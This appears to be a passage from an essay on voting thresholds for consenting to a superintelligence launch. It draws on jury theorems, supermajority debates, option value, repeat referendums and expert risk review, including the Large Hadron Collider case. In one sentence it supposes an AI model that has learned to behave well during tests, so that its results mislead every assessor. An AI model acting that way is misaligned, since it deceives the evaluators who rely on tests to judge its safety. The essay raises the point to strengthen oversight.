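If imposing the risk is as bad as withholding the benefit, the threshold is one half. If it is twice as bad, the threshold is two thirds, and if it is three times as bad, three quarters. A threshold of 90% implies that imposing the risk is nine times as bad as withholding the benefit.

The formula is crude because it averages over people with very different stakes, and adding up harms this way can override explicit refusals. It is still useful because it shows how much weight a threshold gives each no vote. A two-thirds threshold, for example, counts each no vote as much as two yes votes, and anyone who proposes it should be able to explain why that ratio is about right. The ratio should rise with the danger, so a step with a 1% risk of killing everyone needs a higher threshold than one with a 1 in 100,000 risk.

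### Votes as evidence of safety

Suppose every voter would welcome a safe launch of superintelligence and oppose a dangerous one, but they disagree about which it would be. Each vote is then evidence about whether the launch would be safe. The jury theorem, published in 1785 by the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet, shows that if voters are each right more often than not, and make their mistakes independently, a majority of them becomes almost certain to be right as their number grows.

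Condorcet's reasoning also gives a threshold. Let *p* be the probability that a voter judges correctly, and suppose *y* people vote yes and *n* vote no. If the launch is safe, the probability of exactly those votes is *p*ʸ(1 − *p*)ⁿ. If it is dangerous, the probability is (1 − *p*)ʸ*p*ⁿ. Dividing one by the other leaves *p*/(1 − *p*) raised to the power *y* − *n*. Call that margin *m*. By Bayes's rule, which says how evidence should change a probability,

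odds that the launch is safe = prior odds × (*p* / (1 − *p*))ᵐ

A launch is worth the risk if the odds of safety exceed the ratio of the possible loss to the possible gain. Suppose the loss would be 1,000 times the gain, the odds of safety are even before anyone votes, and each voter is right 60% of the time. Each vote in the yes side's margin then multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. A margin of 17 gives odds of 985 to 1, which is just too low, and a margin of 18 gives 1,478 to 1. The margin must therefore be at least 18, or 19 when the number of voters is odd.

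| Voters | Closest vote that justifies a launch | Share voting yes |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | None, since even unanimity gives only 86 to 1 | – |
| 101 | 60 to 41 | 59.4% |
| 1,001 | 510 to 491 | 50.9% |
| 1,000,001 | 500,010 to 499,991 | 50.001% |

In *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, the philosopher Christian List (2002) added the prior odds to Condorcet's formula and argued that a rule meant to find the truth should require a fixed margin of votes, not a fixed proportion. By this measure, List (2003) points out in *What is special about the proportion?*, 10 votes out of 12 are no better evidence than 504 out of 1,000, because the margin is eight in both cases. List also notes that the US Constitution has always required three quarters of the states to ratify an amendment, although their number has grown from 13 to 50. Ten of the original 13 states made a margin of seven. Today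 29 states would make a margin of eight, but the rule requires 38.

Higher stakes hardly change this. If the loss were a million times the gain, the necessary margin would rise only from 18 to 35 votes, so 518 votes out of 1,001 would be enough. Requiring a fixed proportion could even defeat its purpose. If 1,001 voters are each right 60% of the time, about 600 will approve a launch that is safe, and the chance that two thirds will approve it is less than one in 100,000.

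The margin of a vote also indicates how likely the majority is to be right. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) considers 14 AI advisers that are each right 70% of the time. The majority is right 94% of the time on average, but only 84% of the time when the split is 8–6. Whoever runs a safety panel should therefore publish the vote count as well as the verdict.

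All of this assumes that each voter is right more than half the time. List and Goodin (2001) note in *Epistemic Democracy* that if people are usually wrong, the jury theorem works in reverse and a larger electorate is more likely to make the wrong choice. If each voter in the example were right only 40% of the time, a margin of 18 for yes would mean odds of 1,478 to 1 that the launch was dangerous. Condorcet himself feared that very large assemblies would combine "great ignorance with many prejudices". Most people have no way to judge whether a new AI design is safe, so this calculation suits a panel of specialists better than a worldwide vote.

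Voters may also find it easier to recognise safety than danger. Suppose 90% of them would approve a safe launch, but 45% would approve a dangerous one because its faults are hard to see. A yes vote then doubles the odds that the launch is safe, while a no vote divides them by 5.5. With the same stakes and prior odds as before, a launch would need 715 votes out of 1,001, and the necessary share would stay near 71% however many people voted. List shows that in such cases the margin between yes and no votes is no longer enough to determine the decision. If voters tend to approve launches whether or not they are safe, that is one good reason to require a high proportion of yes votes.

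### When everyone can be wrong together

*Jury theorems* calls the idea that huge groups are infallible "incorrect in almost all real applications". One reason is that voters seldom have separate evidence. Jurors all hear the same witnesses, and assessors of an AI model may all read the same test results. If the model has learned to behave well during tests, those results will mislead every careful reader in the same way.

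Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, work out what this does to the odds. In their model the facts produce a body of evidence, and each juror then interprets that evidence independently. Let *p* now be the chance that a juror interprets it correctly, and let *e* be the chance that the evidence itself points the wrong way. With *R* = *p*/(1 − *p*), the formula becomes

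odds of safety = prior odds × ((1 − *e*)*R*ᵐ + *e*) / (*eR*ᵐ + 1 − *e*)

As the margin grows, the fraction approaches (1 − *e*)/*e* and can't exceed it. If *e* is 1% and the prior odds are even, the limit is 99 to 1:

| Margin for yes | Odds if voters err independently | Odds if there is a 1% chance that shared evidence misleads them |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 to 1 | 7 to 1 |
| 11 | 86 to 1 | 46 to 1 |
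| 18 | 1,478 to 1 | 93 to 1 |
| 35 | 1.5 million to 1 | 99 to 1 |

Odds of 99 to 1 leave a 1% chance of catastrophe. If the loss would be 1,000 times the gain, the launch would need odds better than 1,000 to 1, so even a yes vote from every person on Earth could not justify it. Dietrich and List similarly argue that a unanimous jury of ten million might still be unable to convict a defendant beyond reasonable doubt. Adding voters or raising the threshold would not get the odds past 1,000 to 1. Someone would have to reduce the chance of misleading evidence to less than one in 1,000, for instance by running a different kind of test that is unlikely to fail for the same reason.

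Discussion can't remove this limit either. *You All Need to Hear This* (2026) models jurors who draw on a common pool of evidence and then deliberate. In one version, 17 of the 30 items in the pool support the right answer. A juror who saw five random items from the pool would be right 63% of the time, and one who saw all 30 would always be right, so sharing evidence helps. But if 17 of the items were misleading, sharing them all would lead everyone to the wrong answer.

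Requiring a larger majority does help when voters share only part of their error. In the unilateralist's curse model used earlier, half the variance of each person's error might be shared across a very large electorate. A project worth −1 then passes only if the shared error is large enough to win over the required proportion of voters. Misleading nine tenths of them takes a larger shared error than misleading half, and larger errors are rarer.

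| Threshold | Chance that a project worth −1 passes | Chance that a project worth +1 passes |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 8% | 92% |
| Two thirds | 3% | 84% |
| Three quarters | 2% | 77% |
| Nine tenths | 0.4% | 55% |

Here the stakes do affect how large the majority must be. If the two kinds of project are equally common, one that passes at a 90% threshold is about 160 times as likely to be good as bad. Raising that ratio to 1,000 would require a threshold of about 98%, and three quarters of the good projects would then fail.

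The case for requiring a high proportion of votes therefore depends on voters sharing the same errors and on the need to protect people who would be outvoted. A huge possible loss strengthens both arguments, but on its own it would justify only a slightly larger margin.

Near-total agreement can also be a warning sign. *When consensus acquits* considers courts whose judges may have been bribed or intimidated. An honest court would reach a unanimous verdict in a very clear case, but a captured court would reach one whatever the evidence, so a verdict with a little dissent can deserve more trust. The paper's example is the Sanhedrin, the supreme court of ancient Judaea, which by tradition acquitted a defendant if every judge voted to convict. If an AI company pays most of the specialists in a field, their unanimous approval of its model deserves similar suspicion.

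### Why unanimity can backfire

Requiring every member of a safety panel to approve a proposal can make the panel more likely both to approve dangerous proposals and to reject safe ones, even though the rule seems the most cautious available. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) showed that unanimity rules can have this effect because they change how sensible people vote.

Suppose a panel of 11 specialists must decide whether to approve a step that is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. Each specialist is right 80% of the time, and wrongly approving a step is ten times as bad as wrongly refusing it. If approval takes seven votes and everyone votes honestly, the panel approves a dangerous step 0.2% of the time and a safe one 95% of the time. If approval must be unanimous, a panel voting honestly would almost never approve a dangerous step, but it would approve a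 safe one only 9% of the time.

Under unanimity, a member who sees signs of danger has a reason to vote yes anyway, because that vote matters only if the other ten all vote yes. If those ten voted honestly, they all saw signs of safety, and the odds of safety would be about a million to one. The member's own contrary sign would still leave the odds above 260,000 to one. But the others can reason the same way, and the more they do, the weaker their yes votes are as evidence of safety.

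In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model, members who see danger end up voting yes anyway about 53% of the time. The panel then approves a dangerous step 0.6% of the time and a safe one only 34% of the time. Both results are worse than under a seven-vote rule. Enlarging the panel doesn't help, because the chance of approving a dangerous step would rise towards 0.7%. *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* uses the name "Jury Paradox" for the finding that, under unanimity, the chance of convicting an innocent person never falls to zero however many jurors there are.

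The result depends on members voting once, without talking to each other. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) changes the model so that jurors can communicate before voting or a split vote leads to a new trial. Under fairly general conditions, it then makes sense to vote honestly again, and unanimity outperforms every other rule. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* tested groups of three and six people. Under unanimity, many voted for the equivalent of a conviction when their own information pointed to innocence, as the theory predicts, but the groups' verdicts matched the theory less well.

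A panel that must be unanimous should therefore discuss its evidence before voting. If discussion isn't possible, the rule should allow a few dissents. The problem barely arises in a vote of billions, because nobody has reason to think their own ballot will decide the result.

### Whom a supermajority protects

In *Counting the Many*, the political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg rejects most supermajority rules on principle. She argues that a democracy should presume its citizens' judgments are of equal merit, and that a rule giving some citizens' judgments more weight affronts the dignity of the rest. Under a two-thirds rule, for example, it takes two people who want a change to outweigh one who doesn't.

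Schwartzberg also doubts that such rules protect the people who need protection. A threshold gives a veto to any minority large enough, including a rich or powerful one. In the US Senate, opponents of equal rights for Black Americans used the filibuster, which lets a minority prolong debate, against civil rights laws. The Equal Rights Amendment, which would have written equality between the sexes into the US Constitution, expired in 1982 with 35 of the 38 states it needed. It would have been ratified with seven more votes across three state senates.

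Raising the threshold can weaken the smallest group. Suppose 100 voters form two blocs of 40 and one of 20. Under majority rule, any two blocs can win together, so each large bloc has a reason to bargain with the small one. If a proposal needs 67 votes, the two large blocs can still pass it together, but a large bloc and the small one cannot, so the large blocs no longer have that reason to bargain. The small bloc gains a veto only if the threshold goes above 80. A supermajority rule also makes a bad decision harder to repeal, because the losing group must find more allies than it would under majority rule.

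These objections to supermajorities are strong in ordinary politics, where the status quo usually suits people who already have power. They are weaker against a consent rule for superintelligence, because no later vote could reverse an extinction. Schwartzberg accepts that a bias toward one outcome can be justified in a few cases, such as jury trials, where a mistake in one direction is morally worse. Exposing people to a risk of death against their will is a similar case. But the objections would apply in full to a permanent ban, because a minority could keep it in place even if nearly two thirds of humanity wanted to lift it.

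Referendums are a closer comparison than legislation. In *The case for supermajority requirements in referendums*, Qvortrup and Trueblood (2023) argue that binding votes on constitutional questions need more than a bare majority because the results are hard to reverse and leave the losers with nothing. A party that loses an election can oppose the government and try again in a few years, but a vote on leaving a union leaves no room for compromise between staying and going. They argue that requiring wider agreement gives the losers a reason to accept the result, and that a special threshold might have spared Britain years of argument after its 2016 vote to leave the European Union.

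The Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, recommends against such thresholds because it worries about what happens when a proposal fails despite majority support. This happened in British Columbia in 2005, when 57.7% of voters supported a new electoral system that needed 60%. Qvortrup and Trueblood reply that such cases are rare and manageable. Of 413 Swiss referendums between 1866 and 2015, 228 failed, but only nine of them because of the extra requirement to win a majority of cantons.

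Schwartzberg's hardest question for Qvortrup and Trueblood is why a threshold should be 60% and not 70%. They answer that the right number depends on the context. It does, but a designer still needs a way to get from the context to a number, and the ratio of harms is the best one available. The designer should set the threshold before the campaign begins. Qvortrup and Trueblood think a dispute afterwards about what counted as a majority is far more dangerous than a clear failure to reach one.

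### Thresholds in use

Existing rules serve several purposes:

| Decision | Approval needed | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal verdict in England | 10 of 12 jurors, if all 12 cannot agree | To avoid convicting the innocent without letting one juror block a verdict |
| Ending a debate in the US Senate | Three fifths | To let a minority prolong debate |
| Overriding a US president's veto | Two thirds of both houses | To give the president a real check on Congress |
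| Amending Germany's Basic Law | Two thirds of both chambers | To keep the basic rules stable |
| Amending the US Constitution | Two thirds of both houses, then three quarters of the states | To keep the basic rules stable and protect the states |
| Montenegro's independence, 2006 | 55% of votes, with a turnout above 50% | To put a lasting result beyond dispute |
| Electoral reform in British Columbia, 2005 | 60% of votes, and a majority in 60% of districts | To show wide support across the province |

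Most of these thresholds lie between 55% and 75%, but none of the decisions could have killed everyone, so they are weak precedents for a vote that could. They do show that people can accept such rules. Montenegro became independent after clearing its threshold by only about half a percentage point.

A required percentage is also ambiguous unless the rule specifies what it is a percentage of. *Absolute Voting Rules* (Vermeule, 2005) gives the example of a 100-member assembly in which 40 members vote yes, 20 vote no and 40 are absent or abstain. The proposal has two thirds of the votes cast but falls short of a majority of the members. If the percentage is of all members, being absent or abstaining has the same effect as voting no.

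In a worldwide vote, a threshold of two thirds of all adults would be much harder to meet than two thirds of the votes cast. If 60% of the world's 5.6 billion adults voted, about 2.2 billion people, or 40% of adults, would be enough to make up two thirds of the votes cast. The threshold of two thirds of all adults could not be met even if every voter said yes.

Qvortrup and Trueblood favour a minimum turnout, but opponents of a proposal can exploit one. If turnout must reach 50%, a proposal passes when 40% of adults vote yes and 15% vote no, but it fails if the opponents stay at home, because turnout falls to 40%. Requiring a minimum number of yes votes avoids this, since a boycott by opponents doesn't reduce the number of yes votes. A rule could require yes votes from two thirds of those who vote and from at least half of all adults. The two requirements would coincide at a turnout of 75%.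 Counting silence against a proposal suits a consent rule, because someone who hasn't answered hasn't agreed, though it would be unfair in many elections.

### Requiring a large majority either way

Goodin and List describe a supermajority rule that doesn't favour the status quo. It requires the same large majority to adopt either option, and if neither side gets one, the question stays open. They suggest that a government might use such a standard for a mild drug, licensing it if 90% sure that it works, banning it if 90% sure that it does more harm than good, and otherwise letting shops sell it as a folk remedy without official approval.

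This fairness often leads to deadlock, which Goodin and List prove is unavoidable. Suppose a rule treats both options alike and lets any 40 of 100 voters block a proposal. Any 40 voters must then also be able to block its rejection. In a 60–40 vote, the 40 can stop the proposal from passing and the 60 can stop its rejection, so the result is a tie even though one side has far more votes. A rule can have at most two of these three properties: equal treatment of the options, vetoes for minorities, and a clear winner whenever the votes are unequal.

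Leaving a question undecided has consequences, and they usually favor one side. In Ukraine's 1994 parliamentary elections, a candidate needed the support of more than half of all registered voters to win. Low turnout left many seats empty, which in effect helped the Communist Party.

Goodin and List suggest handing undecided questions to another body, such as a court or a lower level of government. That may work in a federation, where one state's choice need not bind the others. It would be a poor way to decide on superintelligence, because it would bring back the unilateralist's curse among countries.

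A symmetrical rule could still work if it included a temporary pause. Approving a launch and adopting a lasting ban would each require two thirds of voters, and any other result would extend the pause until a fixed date. This would favour caution in the short run without letting a minority impose a permanent ban.

The designers of a two-thirds rule would have to specify from the start that a pause applies when neither side reaches two thirds. If 60% of voters opposed a launch and 40% supported it, the pause would stop anyone from building superintelligence until the next vote. If the rule defaulted to today's arrangements instead, the companies could carry on against the wishes of most voters.

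## Voting on a step that cannot be undone

Voters have a reason to refuse to launch superintelligence for now, even when they think it will probably go well, because they can reconsider a refusal but not a fatal launch. The prospect of a later vote also affects their choice, because each voter must guess what the others will do next time.

### What waiting is worth

Suppose an irreversible action will turn out to be worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting now has an expected value of

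0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

Suppose also that a year of research would reveal which outcome to expect. Anyone who waits can then act in the good case and do nothing in the bad one. If a benefit next year counts for 0.9 of the same benefit today, waiting is worth

0.9 × (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0) = 5.4

Quasi-option value is economists' term for the value of the information gained by delaying a decision. Kenneth Arrow, Anthony Fisher and Claude Henry developed the idea in 1974. According to the OECD, this value exists only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. If people could undo the bad outcome at no cost, for instance, they would have no reason to wait.

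Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes the value of learning from the net gain from waiting. Acting now is worth 2, and a year's delay without any research would be worth 0.9 × 2, or 1.8. The research adds 3.6, so the net gain from waiting is 3.4. Because the delay alone loses only 0.2, waiting is worthwhile even if the research has just a 6% chance of settling the question. But the loss from delay is not the same for everyone, since some people will die during it.

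### When people can learn only by acting

If the missing information can come only from acting, waiting only delays the same risk. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) applies this point to harms such as job losses and misinformation. In Gans's model, a regulator chooses how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods. AI brings a benefit but may also do damage that outweighs it, and the regulator is more likely to notice the damage if more people use AI.

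Suppose full adoption of AI brings a benefit of 1 per period, and there is a 60% chance that AI is harmful, in which case the damage is 2. Full adoption then loses 0.2 on average in the first period. If the regulator can withdraw a harmful technology, the trial is still worthwhile, because the 40% chance of finding AI harmless is worth 0.36 in the second period, with a discount factor of 0.9. If adoption is irreversible, the regulator should not start. If the chance of harm is only 40%, the regulator should start even when adoption is irreversible, but at about 78% of full adoption.

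*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) finds that adoption should be gradual when society learns about the risks over time. Gans points out that the paper assumes society learns about them simply as time passes, as if researchers could test the technology in a laboratory.

Nobody would be left to learn from a full-scale trial that caused extinction, so useful evidence has to come from something short of the dangerous step, such as weaker systems or better theory. Without such evidence, voters have to decide on what they already know. In the first example they should act, since 2 is more than 0. If the bad outcome were −1,000 instead of −10, they should refuse until somebody found a safer way to learn.

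The value of waiting also depends on how quickly people learn. In Bostrom's model, waiting helps little if safety research barely progresses, but the best delay is also short if research progresses very fast, because the risk soon falls low enough to launch. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Its plan would slow research, make AI companies more transparent and spread power among more companies and countries. Transparency matters because the public would learn little from 14 years of secret research.

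### How the next vote changes this one

Having the option to wait can leave a group worse off, though it can't hurt a person deciding alone. *The Option to Wait in Collective Decisions* (Messner and Polborn, 2008) gives the example of a university department that can hire a candidate now or leave the post open until next year. Members who are lukewarm about the candidate will vote partly based on what they expect their colleagues to do next year.

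The published version of their model, Messner and Polborn (2012), in *The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules*, covers two periods. Its simplest case works as follows:

1. In each period, a project would give each voter an even chance of a benefit of 1, and would cost everyone the same amount *c*, between 0 and 1.
2. At the first vote, people know whether they would benefit in the first period but not whether they would benefit in the second.
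3. If they approve the project, it runs for both periods and nobody can stop it.
4. If they reject it, they learn whether they would benefit in the second period and vote again with the same threshold.

At the second vote, people simply vote yes if they would benefit. At the first, each compares the value of going ahead with the value of waiting. Going ahead is worth 1.5 − 2*c* to someone who would benefit today and 0.5 − 2*c* to anyone else. In a large electorate, where one vote hardly matters, waiting is worth

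(chance that the project passes next time) × (0.5 − *c*)

About half the voters will benefit next time, so that chance is about one half under a simple-majority rule and close to zero under a two-thirds rule.

If a project is good, with *c* = 0.2, going ahead is worth 0.1 to someone who would not benefit today. Waiting is worth 0.15 to that person under simple majority, so they vote no, but almost nothing under a two-thirds rule, so they vote yes. Early voters are therefore less cautious under the supermajority rule and approve the project unanimously, whereas under simple majority they would postpone it whenever fewer than half of them stood to benefit immediately.

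The effect is reversed for a bad project. If *c* = 0.8, going ahead is worth −0.1 even to someone who would benefit today. Under simple majority, waiting is worth −0.15 to that person, because the project may well pass next time anyway. So they vote for a project they expect to lose by, to collect today's benefit. Under a two-thirds rule, they can safely vote no.

| Cost *c* | Average payoff per voter, simple majority | Average payoff per voter, two thirds |
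|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.7 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 0.8 | −0.38 | 0 |

At costs of 0.3 and 0.7, the two-thirds rule blocks a good project and an equally bad one, so the loss and the gain cancel out. Its overall advantage comes from how it changes votes at 0.2 and 0.8. Messner and Polborn find that if every cost is equally likely, the best threshold lies between 7/11 (63.6%) and two thirds. Simple majority, which would be best if there were only one vote, becomes the worst rule, behind even unanimity.

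Those numbers don't apply to superintelligence. In the model, people's gains and losses are independent, whereas extinction would kill everyone together. A very large electorate would also split so evenly that 64% and 90% thresholds would give nearly the same results. If people already know how a project will affect them, simple majority is again the best rule.

Expectations affect votes in other cases too, and the effect can be dangerous. A high threshold makes people less cautious about projects they believe are good. If they believe the cost is 0.2 when it is really 0.8, they unanimously approve a bad project under the two-thirds rule. Campaigners for a launch could exploit this by telling reluctant voters that such a large majority will never form again.

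### Remaining for now or leaving for good

Britain's 2016 referendum let 51.9% of those voting take the country out of the European Union, a step that would be very hard to reverse, while a vote to remain would have left the question open. *Brexit* (Moldovanu and Rosar, 2021) models this kind of choice as a vote that people can repeat indefinitely. Remaining gives everyone a payoff of ½ per period. Leaving is permanent and gives 1 to the people it suits at the time and 0 to everyone else. The share of people it suits changes with passing events such as a recession or a pandemic.

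Suppose leaving suits 30% of people in six periods out of ten and 55% in the other four, which averages 40%, and each period counts for 0.9 of the one before. Someone whom leaving suits today would value the options as follows:

| Choice today | Expected future | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Leave | – | 4.6 |
| Remain | Voters will always remain | 5.0 |
| Remain | Voters will leave as soon as it suits a majority | 4.3 |

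This person would most like everyone to remain permanently. But if the others seem likely to leave soon anyway, this person would rather leave today and enjoy the short-term gain. Under simple majority, 55% of voters can reason this way and bring about an outcome they all like less than remaining. If they trusted each other to hold out, they would all vote to remain. The result of a simple majority vote therefore depends on what voters expect each other to do, and the loss can be enormous when the future matters much more than the present.

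Requiring one supermajority vote can prevent this. With a 60% threshold, leaving could never win in the example, so nobody would have a reason to hurry. But the designer has to know that 60% is enough. A 55% threshold would have failed. If leaving would usually benefit most people, too high a threshold can keep them waiting a long time. Moldovanu and Rosar find that setting the threshold too low can do far more harm than setting it too high.

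Another rule requires a majority in two consecutive votes. After the British referendum, the economist Kenneth Rogoff suggested two popular votes at least two years apart, followed by a 60% vote in the House of Commons. *Brexit* (Moldovanu and Rosar, 2019), an earlier version of their paper, shows why consecutive votes help. After a no, a yes in the next vote only reopens the question, so nobody gains immediately by voting yes, and people who expect reopening it to end badly will vote no. When remaining for good is best, this works even if each vote needs only a simple majority. But after any refusal, leaving takes at least two more votes, even when it has become clearly right. Requiring a supermajority both times often makes this delay worse.

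Under the last rule, either side must win by a set margin to settle the matter for good, and a closer result leads to another vote. Nigel Farage, who campaigned to leave, described something similar before the referendum when he said that a 52–48 win for remaining would be "unfinished business" but a two-to-one win would end the matter. If voters fear that repeated votes will eventually go wrong, they have a reason to end the process with a large vote to remain while most people still favour remaining. The 2021 paper finds that, when remaining is best and the future matters enough, this prevents a hasty exit whatever margin the rule requires.

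This rule works only if a no vote can be permanent. Britain's Parliament can't bind its successors, so it couldn't guarantee that a ban would last. A ban on superintelligence that voters could lift after 30 years would be easier to defend than a permanent one, but it would protect less against a later mistake.

### Asking until the answer is yes

Suppose a launch is dangerous, but each vote has a 5% chance of wrongly approving it. If a refusal always leads to another vote, the chance that at least one of *n* votes approves the launch is

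1 − 0.95ⁿ

The chance of at least one approval passes one half at the 14th vote. A single approval is enough, even after 13 refusals. The 14th vote comes 13 years after the first if people vote every year, and 65 years after if they vote every five years.

As with successive AI releases, the total chance of error grows more slowly if the mistakes are not independent, and people who consider the same evidence every year will probably give the same answer. But supporters who can choose when to hold the vote can wait for a war scare or an impressive demonstration, which would raise that vote's chance of error above 5%.

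A confirmation vote after each approval helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first vote's. It helps much less if the same misleading evidence influences both votes:

| Rounds of voting | One vote is enough | Confirmation vote, independent mistakes | Confirmation vote that repeats a mistake half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.25% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 23% | 1.2% | 12% |
| 14 | 51% | 3.4% | 30% |
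| 28 | 76% | 6.8% | 51% |

A second vote would be a better check if it came two years after the first, when other researchers had run different tests. After only a week, voters would mostly repeat their mistakes. In Nevada, a constitutional amendment proposed by citizens must pass at two successive general elections. In 2022 about 53% of voters approved a plan for open primaries and ranked-choice voting, and in 2024 about 53% rejected it.

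Confirmation votes also block some good proposals. If each vote has a 90% chance of approving a safe launch, the chance that two in a row approve it is 81%. That is a modest loss when a wrongful refusal lasts only until the next vote and a wrongful approval could be permanent.

### Rules for asking again

Banning repeat votes would avoid this problem, but it would make mistaken refusals permanent. Swiss men rejected women's right to vote in national elections by two to one in 1959, then approved it by the same margin in 1971. A consent rule should therefore allow repeat votes, but supporters of a launch should not control their timing or conditions.

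The simplest safeguard is a minimum interval between votes. British law requires at least seven years between votes on Irish unification in Northern Ireland. For superintelligence, the interval should depend on how long it takes to learn something useful about the risk, and on how many people would die in the meantime. Five years would be a reasonable start. The rule should also fix the date of the next vote in advance so that nobody can time it for a moment of panic or enthusiasm.

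Requiring new evidence is harder. Ireland rejected the EU's Lisbon Treaty in 2008 and approved it in 2009, after other members gave it guarantees on tax, neutrality and abortion. Critics said the government was asking until it got the answer it wanted. The treaty's text had not changed, but the guarantees gave voters something new to consider. An AI company can almost always produce a new test result, so "new evidence" needs a stricter meaning. When voters refuse, an independent body could publish the specific doubts that a developer would have to resolve before an early vote.

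New evidence should be required only for early votes. The scheduled vote should go ahead with or without it, because if every new vote required new evidence, whoever judged the evidence could turn a pause into a permanent ban.

Another option is to raise the threshold after each refusal. Messner and Polborn find that if the two votes can have different thresholds, the first should be close to simple majority and the second at least 63.6%. The option to wait then no longer harms the group. Their model does not include catastrophe, so a vote on superintelligence would need a high threshold the first time too. They also warn that there is usually no objective way to tell whether a proposal is new or an old one in disguise. Defining a repeat by the capability proposed would stop a company from escaping the higher threshold by renaming its project.

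Controlling the total risk through high thresholds alone would block many good projects. To keep the chance of a wrongful approval at 5% over 14 votes, each vote's chance would have to fall to about 0.37%. If half the variance in voters' errors is shared, as in the earlier example of a very large electorate, the threshold would have to rise from about 59% to 90%, which would cut the chance that a good project passes a given vote from 88% to 56%. A confirmation vote with independent mistakes would control the risk while blocking fewer good projects, so it makes sense to combine one with a more moderate threshold.

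Both the first vote and the confirmation vote must come before anyone builds the system, while an approval can still be reversed. The approval should lapse if the developer has not started within a fixed period, because people who approved a launch in 2030 have not agreed to a different system in 2040.

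## Having experts vet the risk first

People who vote before anyone builds a system can't judge it by its results, so they depend on specialists to tell them how dangerous it would be. Expert vetting is an examination by qualified people, before the action, of whether its risk is low enough. Before a public vote, the examiners should publish three things:

1. The risk, as a number with a range. "Very unlikely" can mean one in 20 to one reader and one in a million to another.
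2. The reasoning, in enough detail for a hostile specialist to look for the mistake.
3. The dissent, with the estimates and reasons of members who disagree printed beside those of the majority.

The examiners should leave it to the voters to decide whether the risk is worth taking.

### When the safety argument may be wrong

A calculated risk is only as good as the argument behind it. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg show how to allow for this in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the event that the safety argument is sound. Then

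P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

Experts usually report only P(*X* | *A*), the risk if they are right. Suppose their argument gives one in a billion, has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and would leave a risk of one in a thousand if it were. The overall risk is

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

That is one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of error, so a finer calculation that gave one in a trillion would lower the total by only 0.1%.

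An argument can fail because of a false theory, a model that leaves something out, or a slip in the arithmetic. Ord and colleagues cite Castle Bravo, a 1954 American hydrogen bomb test. Los Alamos designed the bomb, nine years after the laboratory had correctly concluded that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. The designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had treated lithium-7, one of the two forms of lithium in the fuel, as inert. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

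For an argument that gives one in a billion, the overall risk depends almost entirely on the other two numbers:

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |

Both numbers are guesses. Ord and colleagues use the rate at which journals retract papers to estimate roughly how often published arguments fail, but nobody has such a record for arguments about extinction. Leaving the numbers out is still worse, because that assumes experts never make mistakes.

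The formula is also open to abuse, because anyone who wants to block a project can assume that the risk is high if the safety argument is flawed. The assumed risk should be what a sensible person would believe without the safety argument. For example, if a proof that printing presses are harmless contained an error, we would still have no reason to fear printing presses.

### Who checked the Large Hadron Collider

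CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, switched on the Large Hadron Collider in September 2008. Some people feared that its collisions would create a microscopic black hole that swallowed the Earth, or a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that might convert everything it touched into more of itself. Six physicists, most of them from outside CERN, examined these dangers in 2003. Five others, four of whom worked at CERN, updated the review in 2008. A committee of outside physicists who advise CERN's governing council then endorsed the updated review.

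Their main argument needed little new theory. Cosmic rays strike the Earth with at least as much energy as the collider's beams, and the group estimated that these collisions had already equalled about 100,000 collider programmes. But anything a cosmic ray creates moves so fast that it would fly straight through the planet, whereas a collider might make a black hole slow enough to stay. Steven Giddings and Mangano closed this gap by looking at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even a fast black hole. Since old stars of these kinds still exist, such dangerous black holes evidently don't form. Standard theory also predicts that black holes this tiny would evaporate at once.

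Separate arguments like these are the best protection against a flaw in any one of them. If three arguments each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, the chance that all three were wrong would be one in a billion. If the risk in that case were one in a thousand, the overall risk would be one in a trillion. But if there were also a one-in-10,000 chance that a single mistake undermined all three, the overall risk would be about one in ten million, or 800 expected deaths in a world of 8 billion.

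The 2008 group gave no probability and concluded that there was nothing to worry about. Ord and colleagues praised the work's thoroughness but thought it should not be the last word, because someone still had to estimate the chance that the argument was flawed and decide what expected death toll was acceptable. Theoretical physicists had no special training in either task. The physicist Adrian Kent had made a related complaint in 2004 about an earlier American collider. One team had tried to reassure people by proving that the risk was below two in 100 million. Kent replied that, with 6 billion people alive, that bound allowed for up to 120 expected deaths.

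The collider has done no harm, and the reviewers published arguments that any physicist could check. But the review was weaker as a procedure, because the laboratory that wanted to run the machine chose the people who declared it safe and employed most of the final group.

### Asilomar and mirror life

Biologists have twice gone further and held back from work they could have done. In February 1975, scientists met at Asilomar to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA experiments, which researchers had paused the year before. Paul Berg, who led the call for the pause, had put off a plan of his own to insert DNA from a monkey tumour virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut.

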